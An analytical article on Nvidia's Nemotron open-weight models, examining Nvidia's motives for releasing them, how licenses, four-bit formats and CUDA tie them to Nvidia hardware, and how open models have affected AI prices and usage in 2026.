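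By April 26, 2026, the commitment had changed to $30 billion, with payments of up to $7 billion a year continuing into fiscal 2032. In that quarter's report, Nvidia wrote that the agreements would be "primarily used to support our research and development efforts", and that the capacity could shrink or end early. A quarter later, the total was $29 billion, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*.

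Nvidia's research also includes chip design, graphics and self-driving cars, so open models could account for much less than $26 billion. They could also cost more, because Nvidia has expenses besides rented computing, such as the more than 500 technical staff working on Nemotron. The company spent $18.5 billion on research and development in the year to January 2026, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, and its research spending on computing and infrastructure rose 79%. In April it also expected to start leases worth $32.4 billion, mostly for research data centers. None of these figures includes a separate amount for open models.

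Even if Nvidia spent the whole $26 billion on open models, the amount wouldn't show which motive matters most. Spread evenly over five years, that is $5.2 billion a year, less than Nvidia's operating profit in an average week of the quarter to October 2026. An increase of under 2% in annual operating profit would cover the spending, and any of the four motives could plausibly produce an increase of that size.

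### How good does Nvidia want its models to be?

Only the best free model available to a customer holds down the labs' prices, and Nemotron generally hasn't been that model. When Nemotron 3 Super came out in March 2026, it scored lower than a Qwen model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nvidia's emphasis on speed and its many specialized models look more like an effort to increase demand than to lower the labs' prices.

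Nvidia's ambitions seem to be growing, however. On August 11, 2026, The Information reported that the company wanted its next family, Nemotron 4, to challenge the world's best open models. People working on the project expected the largest version to have at least 1 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra, and thought it could be ready as early as late fall. Final training wasn't complete. Nvidia pointed to earlier remarks that it was working on Nemotron 4 but didn't confirm the details, according to a Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg published as *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). Nvidia has since announced Nemotron 4 Super for early 2027.

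If Nvidia succeeds, this will be much closer to what the commoditization argument predicts. But the reported goal is to match other open models, so prices would be affected most for governments and companies that can't or won't use Chinese models. Many of them also want to run AI on their own hardware, so a strong Nemotron 4 could both hold down the labs' prices and bring Nvidia new buyers. It would also test Nvidia's systems at a larger scale, which Briski told WIRED is a reason to build big models.

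### Why publish the data?

Catanzaro told Lambert that there are already plenty of models, and that Nemotron has also succeeded if someone decides to work on AI because of one of its datasets or techniques. His example was CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. In 2006 Nvidia's chief scientist, David Kirk, encouraged people at the University of California, Berkeley, to try it during a visit there. Catanzaro, then a graduate student, spent about fifteen minutes rewriting part of a machine learning program, which then ran about 200 times as fast as his version for an ordinary processor. Other academics used Nvidia's chips to build AlexNet, the image recognition system that started the deep learning boom. Nvidia couldn't have planned that result, and Catanzaro wants to help whichever student makes the next such discovery.

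Lambert noted that publishing the text used to train a model exposes a company to legal risk, which is one reason so few companies do it. Catanzaro said that Nvidia used to be more hesitant about openness but came to see its benefits during 2025.

A company that only wanted to learn about chips would have no reason to take this risk. One that wanted cheaper models might, since the data could help new competitors to the labs, but those competitors would take time to develop their models, whereas a finished model can affect prices as soon as it comes out. The data releases therefore fit best with a plan to increase demand over many years. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia similarly tells investors that it has sped up its open releases "in support of market development".

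The training data also helps customers who want their own version of a model. Cohen gave the example of a company whose policies rule out some of Nvidia's training text. It can leave out that text and train a new model on the rest. A national project can add more text in its own language. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Japanese companies and research institutions were building specialized models with Nemotron, alongside a national AI infrastructure project with the Japanese government. One would expect Nvidia to support such work if it wanted to spread its sales across more buyers, though its executives present control mainly as a benefit to customers. But a company that uses Nemotron through one of the largest cloud providers doesn't reduce Nvidia's dependence on that provider.

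### Why praise competitors?

In the Axios interview, Huang called the Chinese models "excellent" and said that American companies should "absolutely" be able to use them. Catanzaro has praised open models from Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, and Cohen said that Nvidia's researchers often use other companies' open models to test ideas. This behavior makes more sense for a company that sells chips to everyone in the model market than for one trying to win that market. But it does little to show whether Nvidia's aim is to keep models cheap, enlarge demand or spread sales, because a good model from Moonshot can help with all three at no cost to Nvidia.

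Two of Huang's other remarks are more useful for telling these motives apart. He defended distillation, which means training one model on another's output. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese competitors of using it to copy their models' abilities. Huang said that learning from AI and other sources of knowledge is fundamental to intelligence, though he thought companies should face consequences for breaking contracts or violating privacy. Of everything he said, this defense comes closest to what the commoditization argument would predict, because distillation lets a follower catch up cheaply, which narrows the quality gap and weakens the labs' control over prices.

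But he also urged Anthropic to sell everyone access to Claude Mythos, a powerful model it had restricted because of its hacking abilities. He did not suggest that Anthropic release the weights. Selling access would have given Anthropic more revenue and a stronger product to compete with the free models. A company that mainly wanted to weaken the labs would have no reason to ask for this, but the request would make sense for a company that wanted people to use every kind of model more.

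Huang had other reasons to speak well of Chinese models that week. One of them had just caused Nvidia's shares to fall, so he needed to persuade investors that cheap AI was good for chip sales. Nvidia also wanted to sell more in China. In its report for the quarter to April, the company said it didn't yet know whether China would allow imports of its H200 chips.

In the same report, Nvidia warned investors that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers run it on competitors' hardware, a risk he did not mention in his remarks to Axios.

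### Can Nvidia gain without hurting the labs?

If the world needs both open and closed models, as Huang claims, Nvidia can gain without taking anything from the labs. In the earlier example with one chipmaker and one lab, each company charged 33.3 per unit and earned 1,111. Suppose a free model adds 20 units of use by companies that would never have sent their data to the lab. If prices stay the same, the larger market raises the chipmaker's profit to 1,778, and the lab still earns 1,111.

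This isn't commoditization, because nothing pushes the price of the closed model towards its cost. Nvidia would be giving away a complement to attract customers the labs don't serve. It would also have good reason to want the labs to stay profitable, since they spend much of their money on computing.

But anyone can download a free model, including the labs' existing customers. Huang said that people will keep paying for convenience, reliability and better performance. Those advantages are the quality gap in the earlier example, where the lab's profit still fell from 1,111 to 800 with a gap of 20. So Huang could be right that closed models will survive, and the labs could still lose part of their margin to the chipmaker.

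Nvidia's leaders would gain little by announcing that they want to commoditize AI models. Nvidia sells to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a plan to reduce those companies' profits would give them another reason to buy chips elsewhere. The leaders' silence about this motive is therefore weak evidence against it. Their repeated support for closed models, including Huang's request that Anthropic sell more, is somewhat stronger evidence against it.

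The effect may differ across the market. Huang expects agents to combine open and closed models, and Nvidia promotes Nemotron for the routine steps in an agent's work. If customers follow that advice, competition could push the price of routine work down towards its cost while the labs keep high margins on the hardest tasks. The labs also sell small models for routine work, such as Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. On its release, Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia gives away, scored about the same as Haiku on Artificial Analysis's index.

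## Do Nvidia's free models keep their users on Nvidia chips?

Cheap models help Nvidia only if enough of the extra work runs on its own chips, and in the earlier example keeping half of all use wasn't enough. Nvidia could try to keep users by using a model's license to restrict which hardware can run it, by releasing a model that other chips can't run, or by releasing one that runs fastest on its own chips. The first two methods could keep every user, while greater speed keeps only the users who find it worth the price of the chips.

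### What the license allows

Nvidia releases Nemotron 3 Ultra and the Nemotron 3.5 models under OpenMDW-1.1, a license that places no conditions on hardware or on the models' output. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, wrote the license and announced in May that Nvidia would also use it for future Nemotron releases (Linux Foundation, 2026). *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) submitted the full text to the body that certifies open-source licenses. The license lets anyone "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", free of charge, and covers patents and trade secrets as well as copyright. People who pass a model on must include the license and the original notices.

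A user loses these rights by suing anyone over a claim that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first. The license also makes users responsible for clearing any rights that other people have in the model. The lawyer Pamela Chestek, replying in *For Approval*, seems to have had this in mind when she warned that a user could lose a whole business for failing at an impossible task.

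Nemotron 3 Nano and Super come under an earlier license, which NVIDIA (2025) wrote itself. It doesn't restrict hardware either. It is perpetual and irrevocable and allows commercial use and modified versions, but it also ends if the user brings a patent or copyright suit over the model. Users must obey American export and sanctions law, which limits who may receive the model and where. An older NVIDIA license had a condition against bypassing a model's safety guardrails, but neither current license has one.

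Nemotron's licenses let anyone run the models on chips from AMD, Google or Amazon. They don't cover CUDA or Nvidia's other software, which have their own terms.

### Four-bit numbers

Developers usually store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra using NVFP4, its four-bit format. One bit holds the sign, and the other three can represent only eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Every block of 16 weights therefore shares a scaling factor. If the largest weight in a block is 0.03, a scaling factor of 0.005 lets 6 stand for 0.03. A weight of 0.011 is 2.2 times the scaling factor, so it rounds to 2, which stands for 0.010.

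The scaling factor adds eight bits per block, or half a bit per weight, so each weight averages 4.5 bits. Super has 120.6 billion weights, which fill 241 gigabytes in BF16, 121 in the eight-bit format FP8, and 68 if all of them are in NVFP4. Nvidia's published four-bit version is a little larger because it keeps some sensitive layers at higher precision.

Using fewer bits per number also saves time. To generate each token, the chip reads the weights it needs from memory. For a single user of Super, that is about 25 gigabytes in BF16 and 7 in NVFP4. Chips with circuits for four-bit arithmetic can also do more multiplications at once. Other chips can still store the weights in four bits and expand them before each calculation, which keeps the memory savings but not the faster arithmetic.

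Nvidia's Blackwell chips have four-bit circuits, while its older Hopper and Ampere chips don't. According to NVIDIA, the same NVFP4 file runs on all three, though NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super*, a deployment guide, marks the fast four-bit routines for much of the model as "Blackwell only". Lambda, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, measured Super's speed with 32 requests running at once:

| Chips | Format | Tokens written per second | Per chip |
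|---|---|---|---|
| One B200 (Blackwell) | NVFP4 | 1,517 | 1,517 |
| Two B200s | NVFP4 | 2,057 | 1,029 |
| Two B200s | FP8 | 1,847 | 924 |
| Two H100s (Hopper) | FP8 | 1,116 | 558 |
| Four A100s (Ampere) | BF16 | 553 | 138 |

On the same two B200s, NVFP4 was only 11% faster than FP8. It helps more by letting the model fit comfortably on one chip, which produces 64% more output per chip than the two-chip FP8 setup. Most of the remaining gap to the H100s and A100s is probably because those chips are older.

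Users can get a good Nemotron model without NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format. *Nemotron 3 Super*, Nvidia's technical report on the model (2026), lists downloads in BF16, FP8 and NVFP4, with almost the same accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, they scored 83.7, 83.6 and 83.3. All the major AI chips support BF16, and their owners can compress the BF16 version themselves. Nvidia's conversion to four bits took less than two hours on one server with eight GPUs.

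AMD's recent chips have circuits for MXFP4, an industry-standard four-bit format. MXFP4 uses larger blocks and coarser scaling factors than NVFP4, and Nvidia considers it less accurate. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists BF16 and NVFP4 versions of both models but no FP8 version, so newer releases may mean more work for owners of chips that are fast in eight bits but not in four.

Older chips that lack four-bit circuits can still run models with four-bit weights. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes how engineers ran a Chinese model with 284 billion weights, most of them in four bits, on four of these older chips, AMD's MI250 accelerators. The system generated 89 tokens per second for one user and 1,327 for 64 users together. The engineers had to do a lot of work, first to get correct output and then to make it fast.

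### A design tuned to Nvidia's hardware

Nvidia also designed Super's structure around the limits of its hardware. The parts of the model that switch on and off are small networks called experts. Reading the experts' weights from memory takes time, and so does sending data between the chips that hold them. Super's design, LatentMoE, cuts both the reading and the sending by a factor of four. It shrinks each token from a list of 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before sending it to the experts, and expands the result afterwards. Nvidia uses the saving to include four times as many experts. Each layer has 512, and 22 of them work on each token.

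Memory and connections limit other companies' chips too, so LatentMoE should help there as well, though perhaps by a different amount.

Another design choice depends more directly on Blackwell. Super's Mamba layers, which reduce the computation needed for long texts, update a running summary with every token. Storing the summary's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 saves time, but with ordinary rounding the errors build up. In Nvidia's tests, the model then wrote up to 40% more tokens to solve the same programming problems. Rounding up or down at random fixed this, because the errors tend to cancel out. Blackwell has a built-in instruction for random rounding, which is one reason Nvidia chose it. But storing the summary as whole numbers with scaling factors worked nearly as well, and that method could be used on chips without the instruction.

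Nvidia measured Super at up to 2.2 times the speed of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, when both wrote very long answers on B200 GPUs. When Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the models long documents and asked for short answers, Super was only about 10% faster per GPU. A customer with that kind of work would lose little speed by choosing another model that runs well on other chips.

### CUDA and the serving software

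To run a model, a company needs a serving program, which loads the weights, groups users' requests and sends the calculations to the chips. Kernels, small pieces of code written for a particular type of chip, perform the calculations. Nvidia's kernels use CUDA. A new model design often needs new kernels, and a chip without them either can't run the model or has to use much slower general-purpose code.

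TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving program, works only on Nvidia GPUs. But Nemotron also runs on vLLM and SGLang, two open-source alternatives that support AMD chips. vLLM could run Nemotron Ultra on the day the model was released (vLLM, 2026).

It isn't clear how well Nemotron works on AMD chips. Nvidia lists only its own GPUs as supported hardware, and the default setup in vLLM's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B BF16* is eight Nvidia H200s. There don't seem to be any published speed tests of Super or Ultra on AMD, Google or Amazon chips. Amazon and Google offer Nemotron in their clouds, but they also rent out Nvidia GPUs, so this doesn't show that it runs on Trainium or TPUs.

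The release of DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 gives some idea of what moving a model to different chips can involve. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tested the largest version from its first day. The inference programs vLLM and SGLang could run it on Nvidia chips immediately. On AMD's MI355X, the model produced one or two tokens per second for each user, slower than most people read, and its four-bit weights didn't work. AMD's engineers then replaced the general-purpose code with specialized kernels, and by day 26 the model ran more than 100 times as fast.

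TensorRT-LLM did badly at first because one of its kernels was written for a layer width of 4,096, while the new model's was 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the error message without fixing the cause, so for over a week the software ran but produced garbage. Shan and colleagues eventually fixed it themselves. So Nvidia's advantage at launch came from the CUDA versions of open-source programs, which many people outside the company help to maintain. Customers get the same benefit with almost any popular open model, not just Nemotron.

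### Paid support and training recipes

NIM packages a model with the software to serve it, for companies that don't want to set this up themselves. It is the only way of getting Nemotron from Nvidia that costs money. A company that runs NIM on its own machines needs a license for Nvidia's AI Enterprise software, which has a list price of $4,500 per GPU per year, or $36,000 for a server with eight GPUs. In the cloud, the license costs $1 per GPU per hour on top of renting the GPU.

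A company that has trained its staff on NIM and relies on Nvidia's support may not want to change chips. But Nvidia lets anyone use the weights in production without NIM, and NIM offers the same interface as OpenAI's service, so a customer can replace NIM without rewriting its applications. NIM's fee also gives customers a reason to try vLLM, which is free.

Most users will never train a model, but developers who want to train Nemotron further on other companies' chips face more obstacles. Nvidia's recipe for four-bit training uses its Transformer Engine and cuBLAS libraries, which contain code written for its GPUs. Anyone using TPUs would have to replace that code or train in 16 bits. The training data isn't specific to any chip, and other tools, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library, can also train Nemotron.

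Some of the data carries legal restrictions, though they don't concern hardware. Nvidia licenses its main collections of pretraining text only for a company's internal training and can end the agreement on 30 days' notice. The company then has 14 days to delete its copies. A competitor building its own model on this text would depend on Nvidia's continued permission. Most of the data for later training stages has a much looser license.

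### Open models on rival chips

Nvidia's competitors put much of their effort into models from developers other than Nvidia. AMD (2026) had the Chinese model MiniMax M3 running on its chips the day it was released in June. By September, engineers from AMD and Embedded LLM had raised the model's speed on AMD's MI355X from 109 to 342 tokens per second per GPU, according to vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026). Muse Spark Open, another open-weight model, launched with support for Nvidia and AMD chips and some early support for Google's TPUs (vLLM's release notes).

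*AMD Instinct MI355X GPU platform vs NVIDIA HGX B200 GPU platform* (Lewis, Fellows and Moccari, July 2026) compares AMD and Nvidia chips on three open models. Its "tokens per dollar" figures are estimates based on average cloud prices.

| Model | AMD speed relative to Nvidia | AMD tokens per dollar relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1.27 | 2.11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.86 | 1.42 |

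The study had an unnamed partner, and a cloud company that specializes in AMD hardware supplied the AMD chips. The average prices for the two chips come from partly different sets of cloud companies. Vultr, which rents out both, charged $2.59 an hour for the MI355X and $3.50 for the B200. At those prices AMD keeps an advantage on Kimi K2.6, the model on which Nvidia's chip was faster, but the advantage shrinks from 42% to about 16%.

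But customers can also buy Nvidia's larger systems. Shan and colleagues found in June that one of its 72-GPU racks, the GB300 NVL72, ran DeepSeek V4 better than every other system they tested, including the MI355X.

#### Did DeepSeek build V4 for Huawei?

DeepSeek's V4 is the best-known case of an open model adapted to the hardware of an Nvidia rival. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and the Chinese company Huawei makes an alternative called Ascend. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek had worked closely with Huawei to make sure V4 would run on Ascend chips. Huawei announced support for V4 within hours of its release.

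Shan and colleagues describe V4 as partly designed for Ascend and report that DeepSeek has run part of its own paid service on Huawei chips since launch day. Only Nvidia's and Huawei's software worked properly at launch, whereas only Nvidia's did when DeepSeek released its previous generation.

DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), explains one technique that should make such moves easier. When a model's experts are on different chips, the chips lose time sending data to each other. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, so that one group can calculate while the next receives its data. The calculation completely hides the delay if

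C / B ≤ 6,144

where C is the number of operations a chip can do per second and B is the number of bytes it can exchange with other chips per second. By this formula, a chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second needs a connection of about 163 gigabytes per second, and a faster one adds little. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and found that it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast.

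Part of what Nvidia sells is very fast connections, so a design that needs them less makes Nvidia's systems easier to replace. V4 still benefits from them, however, since Shan and colleagues attribute the GB300's lead mainly to the connections inside the rack.

The public version of this V4 code is written in Nvidia's CUDA, so it would be wrong to conclude that DeepSeek optimized the model for Huawei instead of Nvidia. Huawei also couldn't supply enough hardware at first. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned capacity would be limited until Huawei shipped its new Ascend systems in large numbers, which DeepSeek expected in the second half of 2026. Shan and colleagues hadn't yet published a direct speed comparison of Ascend and Nvidia chips.

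### What the Nemotron Coalition's partners promise

In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that would work with it on open models. The eight founding members were Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral AI, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. If the members had agreed to build only for Nvidia's chips, the coalition would be a much stronger tie to those chips than any number format.

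Nvidia's announcement lists only "expected contributions" and what members "may contribute", so members don't appear to have made binding commitments. The first project, which will be the basis for Nemotron 4, is a model that Nvidia and Mistral are developing on Nvidia's DGX Cloud. Mistral's engineers will probably learn more about Nvidia's systems from this work, and they may find it convenient to keep using them. But nothing Nvidia has described would stop Mistral from moving its other models to AMD or Google chips.

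### Which ties are strong?

| Possible tie | Kind of barrier | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Model license | None for hardware | None |
| NVFP4 | Speed and memory use | Weak, since a BF16 version is available |
| LatentMoE and Mamba | Speed, and missing kernels at first | Probably weak, but untested on rival chips |
| CUDA kernels and serving software | Technical at first, then speed | Strong for new models and small companies |
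| NIM and paid support | Contract and convenience | Weak to moderate |
| Four-bit training recipes | Technical, until somebody rewrites the code | Moderate, for the few who train models |
| Nemotron Coalition | Habit and shared work | Weak |

The strongest tie, CUDA, existed long before Nemotron and helps Nvidia whichever open model a customer picks. It is weakest for the largest cloud and internet companies, which supply just over half of Nvidia's revenue and, unlike a company with a few GPUs, can write their own kernels. Customers who buy tokens from a host don't choose the hardware, and the host will use whatever serves the model most cheaply. Vultr, which hosts Nemotron, already has both Nvidia's and competing chips in its data centers.

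Nvidia couldn't gain much by tying Nemotron more closely to its own chips. If Nemotron ran badly on AMD chips, owners of those chips could use GPT-OSS, Qwen or Kimi instead. These ties also don't affect people who never use Nemotron. For example, if competition from free models makes Google lower the price of Gemini, customers will use Gemini more, and much of that extra work will run on Google's TPUs.

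## Have open models made AI cheaper to use?

AI of a given quality gets several times cheaper every year, and open models are probably part of the reason. It is hard to tell how much they contribute, because chips and algorithms keep improving and closed developers also undercut one another. Nvidia's own models seem to have contributed little so far.

### What a million tokens costs

In July 2026 Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, then the highest-scoring model on general sale. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek charged 87 cents for V4, both open models. Going by these prices, a company could cut its bill by 70% by switching to Kimi K3, or by 98% by switching to V4.

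But 87 cents was an unusually low price for running V4. DeepSeek had set a list price of $3.48 for V4 Pro, the largest version, but offered a 75% discount from the start and made it permanent at the end of May, according to VibecodedThis' *DeepSeek's V4-Pro Discount Is Now the Official Price* (2026). Other companies that ran the same weights on their own hardware didn't match the discounted price. The comparison site LLM Reference listed Novita AI at $3.38 and Fireworks at $3.48. DeepSeek may have had lower costs than these hosts or been willing to earn less. It has since raised the price to $1.98 for most of the week and $3.96 for peak hours, which match the Chinese working day, according to its *Models & Pricing*.

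Moonshot's best model has also become more expensive. Kimi (2026), a price guide on Moonshot's website, lists the older Kimi K2.6 at $4 per million output tokens, so K3 cost almost four times as much. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token (Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*).

The top closed models have become cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* each list a price of $40 for the company's best model, down from $50 for the previous version. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* gives the median price that hosts charge for Nvidia's largest model.

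Users pay for input as well as output, so Artificial Analysis also calculates a blended price. It assumes that of every ten tokens, seven are input already in the host's cache, two are new input and one is output. The table applies the same mix to the developers' own price lists.

| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Blended price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8 | $40 | $5.88 |
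| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8 | $40 | $5.74 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | about $2 | about $10 | $1.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $2 | $10 | $1.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | Open | $1.32 | $3.96 | $0.69 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | $0.55 | $2.30 | $0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | Open | $0.66 | $1.98 | $0.35 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, costs about a quarter as much as the leading closed models, but slightly more than GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two November models. Its blended price, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, is a third lower than K3's. The input and output prices in the table assume that Moonshot cut every price by a third.

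### Why price per token misleads

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept the output price at $50, but the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the average cost of a task rose from $3.14 to $3.76. The average would have been about $5.16 if Anthropic had not also cut the price of cached input.

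Users can also change how many tokens a model uses. Fable 5.1 has five effort settings, and the highest used 11 times as many tokens as the lowest to raise its score from 58 to 66. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $50, it said it had trained the model to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

Cost per task is a better measure. Artificial Analysis calculates it from its Intelligence Index, a set of tests in areas such as coding, science and office work. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives these results for July:

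| Model | Weights | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 56 | $1.80 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 54 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 51 | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | 51 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 51 | $0.21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol cost twice as much as Kimi K3 per output token but only 11% more per task. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the cheapest model at its level until two closed models undercut it that month.

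The lead on cost changed again within weeks, when DeepSeek updated V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4, on July 31. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison shows it scoring 50 at about $0.028 per task, roughly a seventh of GPT-5.6 Luna's cost. Open models have often been the cheapest way to complete a task, but by November 17 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models offered the lowest cost per task at most levels of quality, according to Artificial Analysis.

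Artificial Analysis keeps making its index harder, so scores and costs are comparable only within one version. The unchanged Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 48 in June and 12 in December, when it cost $2.50 per task. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model at $10.85 per task, apparently on the same version of the index. If so, Nemotron was about 22 times cheaper per output token but only about four times cheaper per task, and it did much worse on the tasks.

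### How fast does the price of a fixed quality fall?

The best models improve each year, so comparing their prices across years mixes changes in price with changes in quality. Researchers avoid this by choosing a benchmark score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it.

In 2024 the investment firm a16z, which profits when AI companies do well, compared the prices over time of models with the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later the cheapest model with that score was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, at 6 cents per million tokens, a thousandth of the price. The price of a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, had fallen by a factor of about 62.

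The research organization Epoch AI looked at six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls had all happened in the most recent year and might not continue.

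*The Price of Progress* (2025), a later study based on Epoch AI's benchmark data, estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about five to ten a year. It also cites research showing that the cost of getting one correct answer from a model fell by a factor of 24.5 per year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2 on AIME 2024, a harder competition.

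The estimates differ so much partly because they start at different points. The developer of the first model to reach a given score has no competition at that level and can charge a lot. The price then drops sharply once a second model reaches the same score. A five- to tenfold price drop each year is probably the most useful range. At the lower end, a job that costs $100 today would cost $20 in a year and $4 in two. These figures apply only if the work stays equally difficult, so a company that gives its AI harder jobs every year may see its bill go up.

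### What makes the price fall?

Better chips explain the smaller part of the fall in AI prices. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar spent on AI chips rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. If the price of AI of a fixed quality falls by a factor of five to ten a year, chips account for a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 for everything else. This split is rough because it ignores electricity and how heavily hosts use their chips.

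The rest of the price drop comes from better algorithms, which let smaller models do the work of larger ones, and from lower profit margins. Open models help separate these two causes. Several companies can host the same weights, so none can keep a large margin for long, and their prices fall mostly because their costs do. A closed model's price can also fall because its developer accepts less profit.

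*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that prices of open models fell considerably more slowly than the lowest prices overall, as one would expect if closed developers' margins had shrunk. The paper suggests that cheap open models may have forced down the prices of the closed models that came after them, especially around May 2024. But closed developers competing with each other could have produced the same pattern, so the paper doesn't isolate the effect of open models, though it is the closest thing to a study of that effect alone.

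A proper test would compare how closed developers' prices changed after a major open release for work that open models can do and for work they can't do yet. OpenAI's prices in September 2026 allow a crude version of this test. According to the AI infrastructure company Yotta Labs (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 at double the rate of its previous flagship. On September 22 it released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the price of the models they replaced. OpenAI's price list confirms the cut for Sol, from $20 to $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI therefore charged more for its top model, with which no open model could compete, while cutting prices in the range where GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek were strong.

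This fits the idea that open models hold prices down, but two closed models, Grok and Muse Spark, were also competing in the same range. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both cut the price of their best models by 20%, to the same figure, although open models were still behind those models. Rivalry between the two labs is a more natural explanation for these cuts.

The causes also overlap, because developers of open models often publish their methods, as DeepSeek did with V4, and closed developers can use these to lower their own costs. Crediting any resulting savings entirely to better algorithms would understate what open models contributed.

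### How much use goes to open models?

The best public data come from OpenRouter, where the closed models of the four leading American labs had fallen to 23% of traffic by July 2026. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz found that six models handled 80% of the tokens in the week of August 10. He estimated that they delivered about 77% of the best model's performance at a blended price of 50 cents per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5.

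Tunguz also reports that about 84% of tokens went to models below the state of the art. This figure includes inexpensive closed models, so it is not the share that went to open models.

OpenRouter's data overrepresent customers who switch easily, and they measure tokens rather than spending. If cheap models handled 80% of tokens at 50 cents per million and the rest cost $5 per million, the cheap models would account for less than a third of spending.

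Tunguz's second dataset comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software. A month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp's customers bought and 11% of their Anthropic spending. Most of these customers evidently thought a cheaper Claude model was good enough, so their alternative to the most expensive model was often another closed model.

In mid-2025 open models still accounted for only about a fifth of OpenRouter's tokens, although they were far cheaper. Interconnects suggests this is because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and people pay extra for those. Once an open model can do a task, its cost drops dramatically, but by then people are paying for closed models to do newer tasks.

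Another common measure is the number of modified versions that people publish. Xu and colleagues cite Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. They note that this count measures published models, not market share. A derivative may have millions of users or none.

#### Is one token in four from an open model?

In August 2026, The Motley Fool's *Jensen Huang's Push for Open-Weight AI Models* reported Huang as saying that roughly one in four AI tokens came from open models. The article doesn't say when or where he said this, or how the tokens were counted.

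The one-in-four figure is close to open models' share of OpenRouter in 2025, so it may have come from similar data. A direct count of the world's tokens would require figures from Google, OpenAI and every company that runs a model privately, and there doesn't seem to be a public dataset that includes them all. The figure could be about right, but it is unsupported and comes from someone whose company benefits if people believe that open models are popular.

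### How far behind are open models?

Developers of closed models can charge the most for abilities that no open model has yet. Several groups have measured how long that advantage lasts by checking how much earlier a closed model reached the best open model's score.

| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall capability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, overall capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
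| Artificial Analysis scores | Mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, assembling IKEA furniture from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking and other cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |

The Epoch AI figures are from its *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI compares the early 2026 gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The calculation from Artificial Analysis scores is from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks 324 open models.

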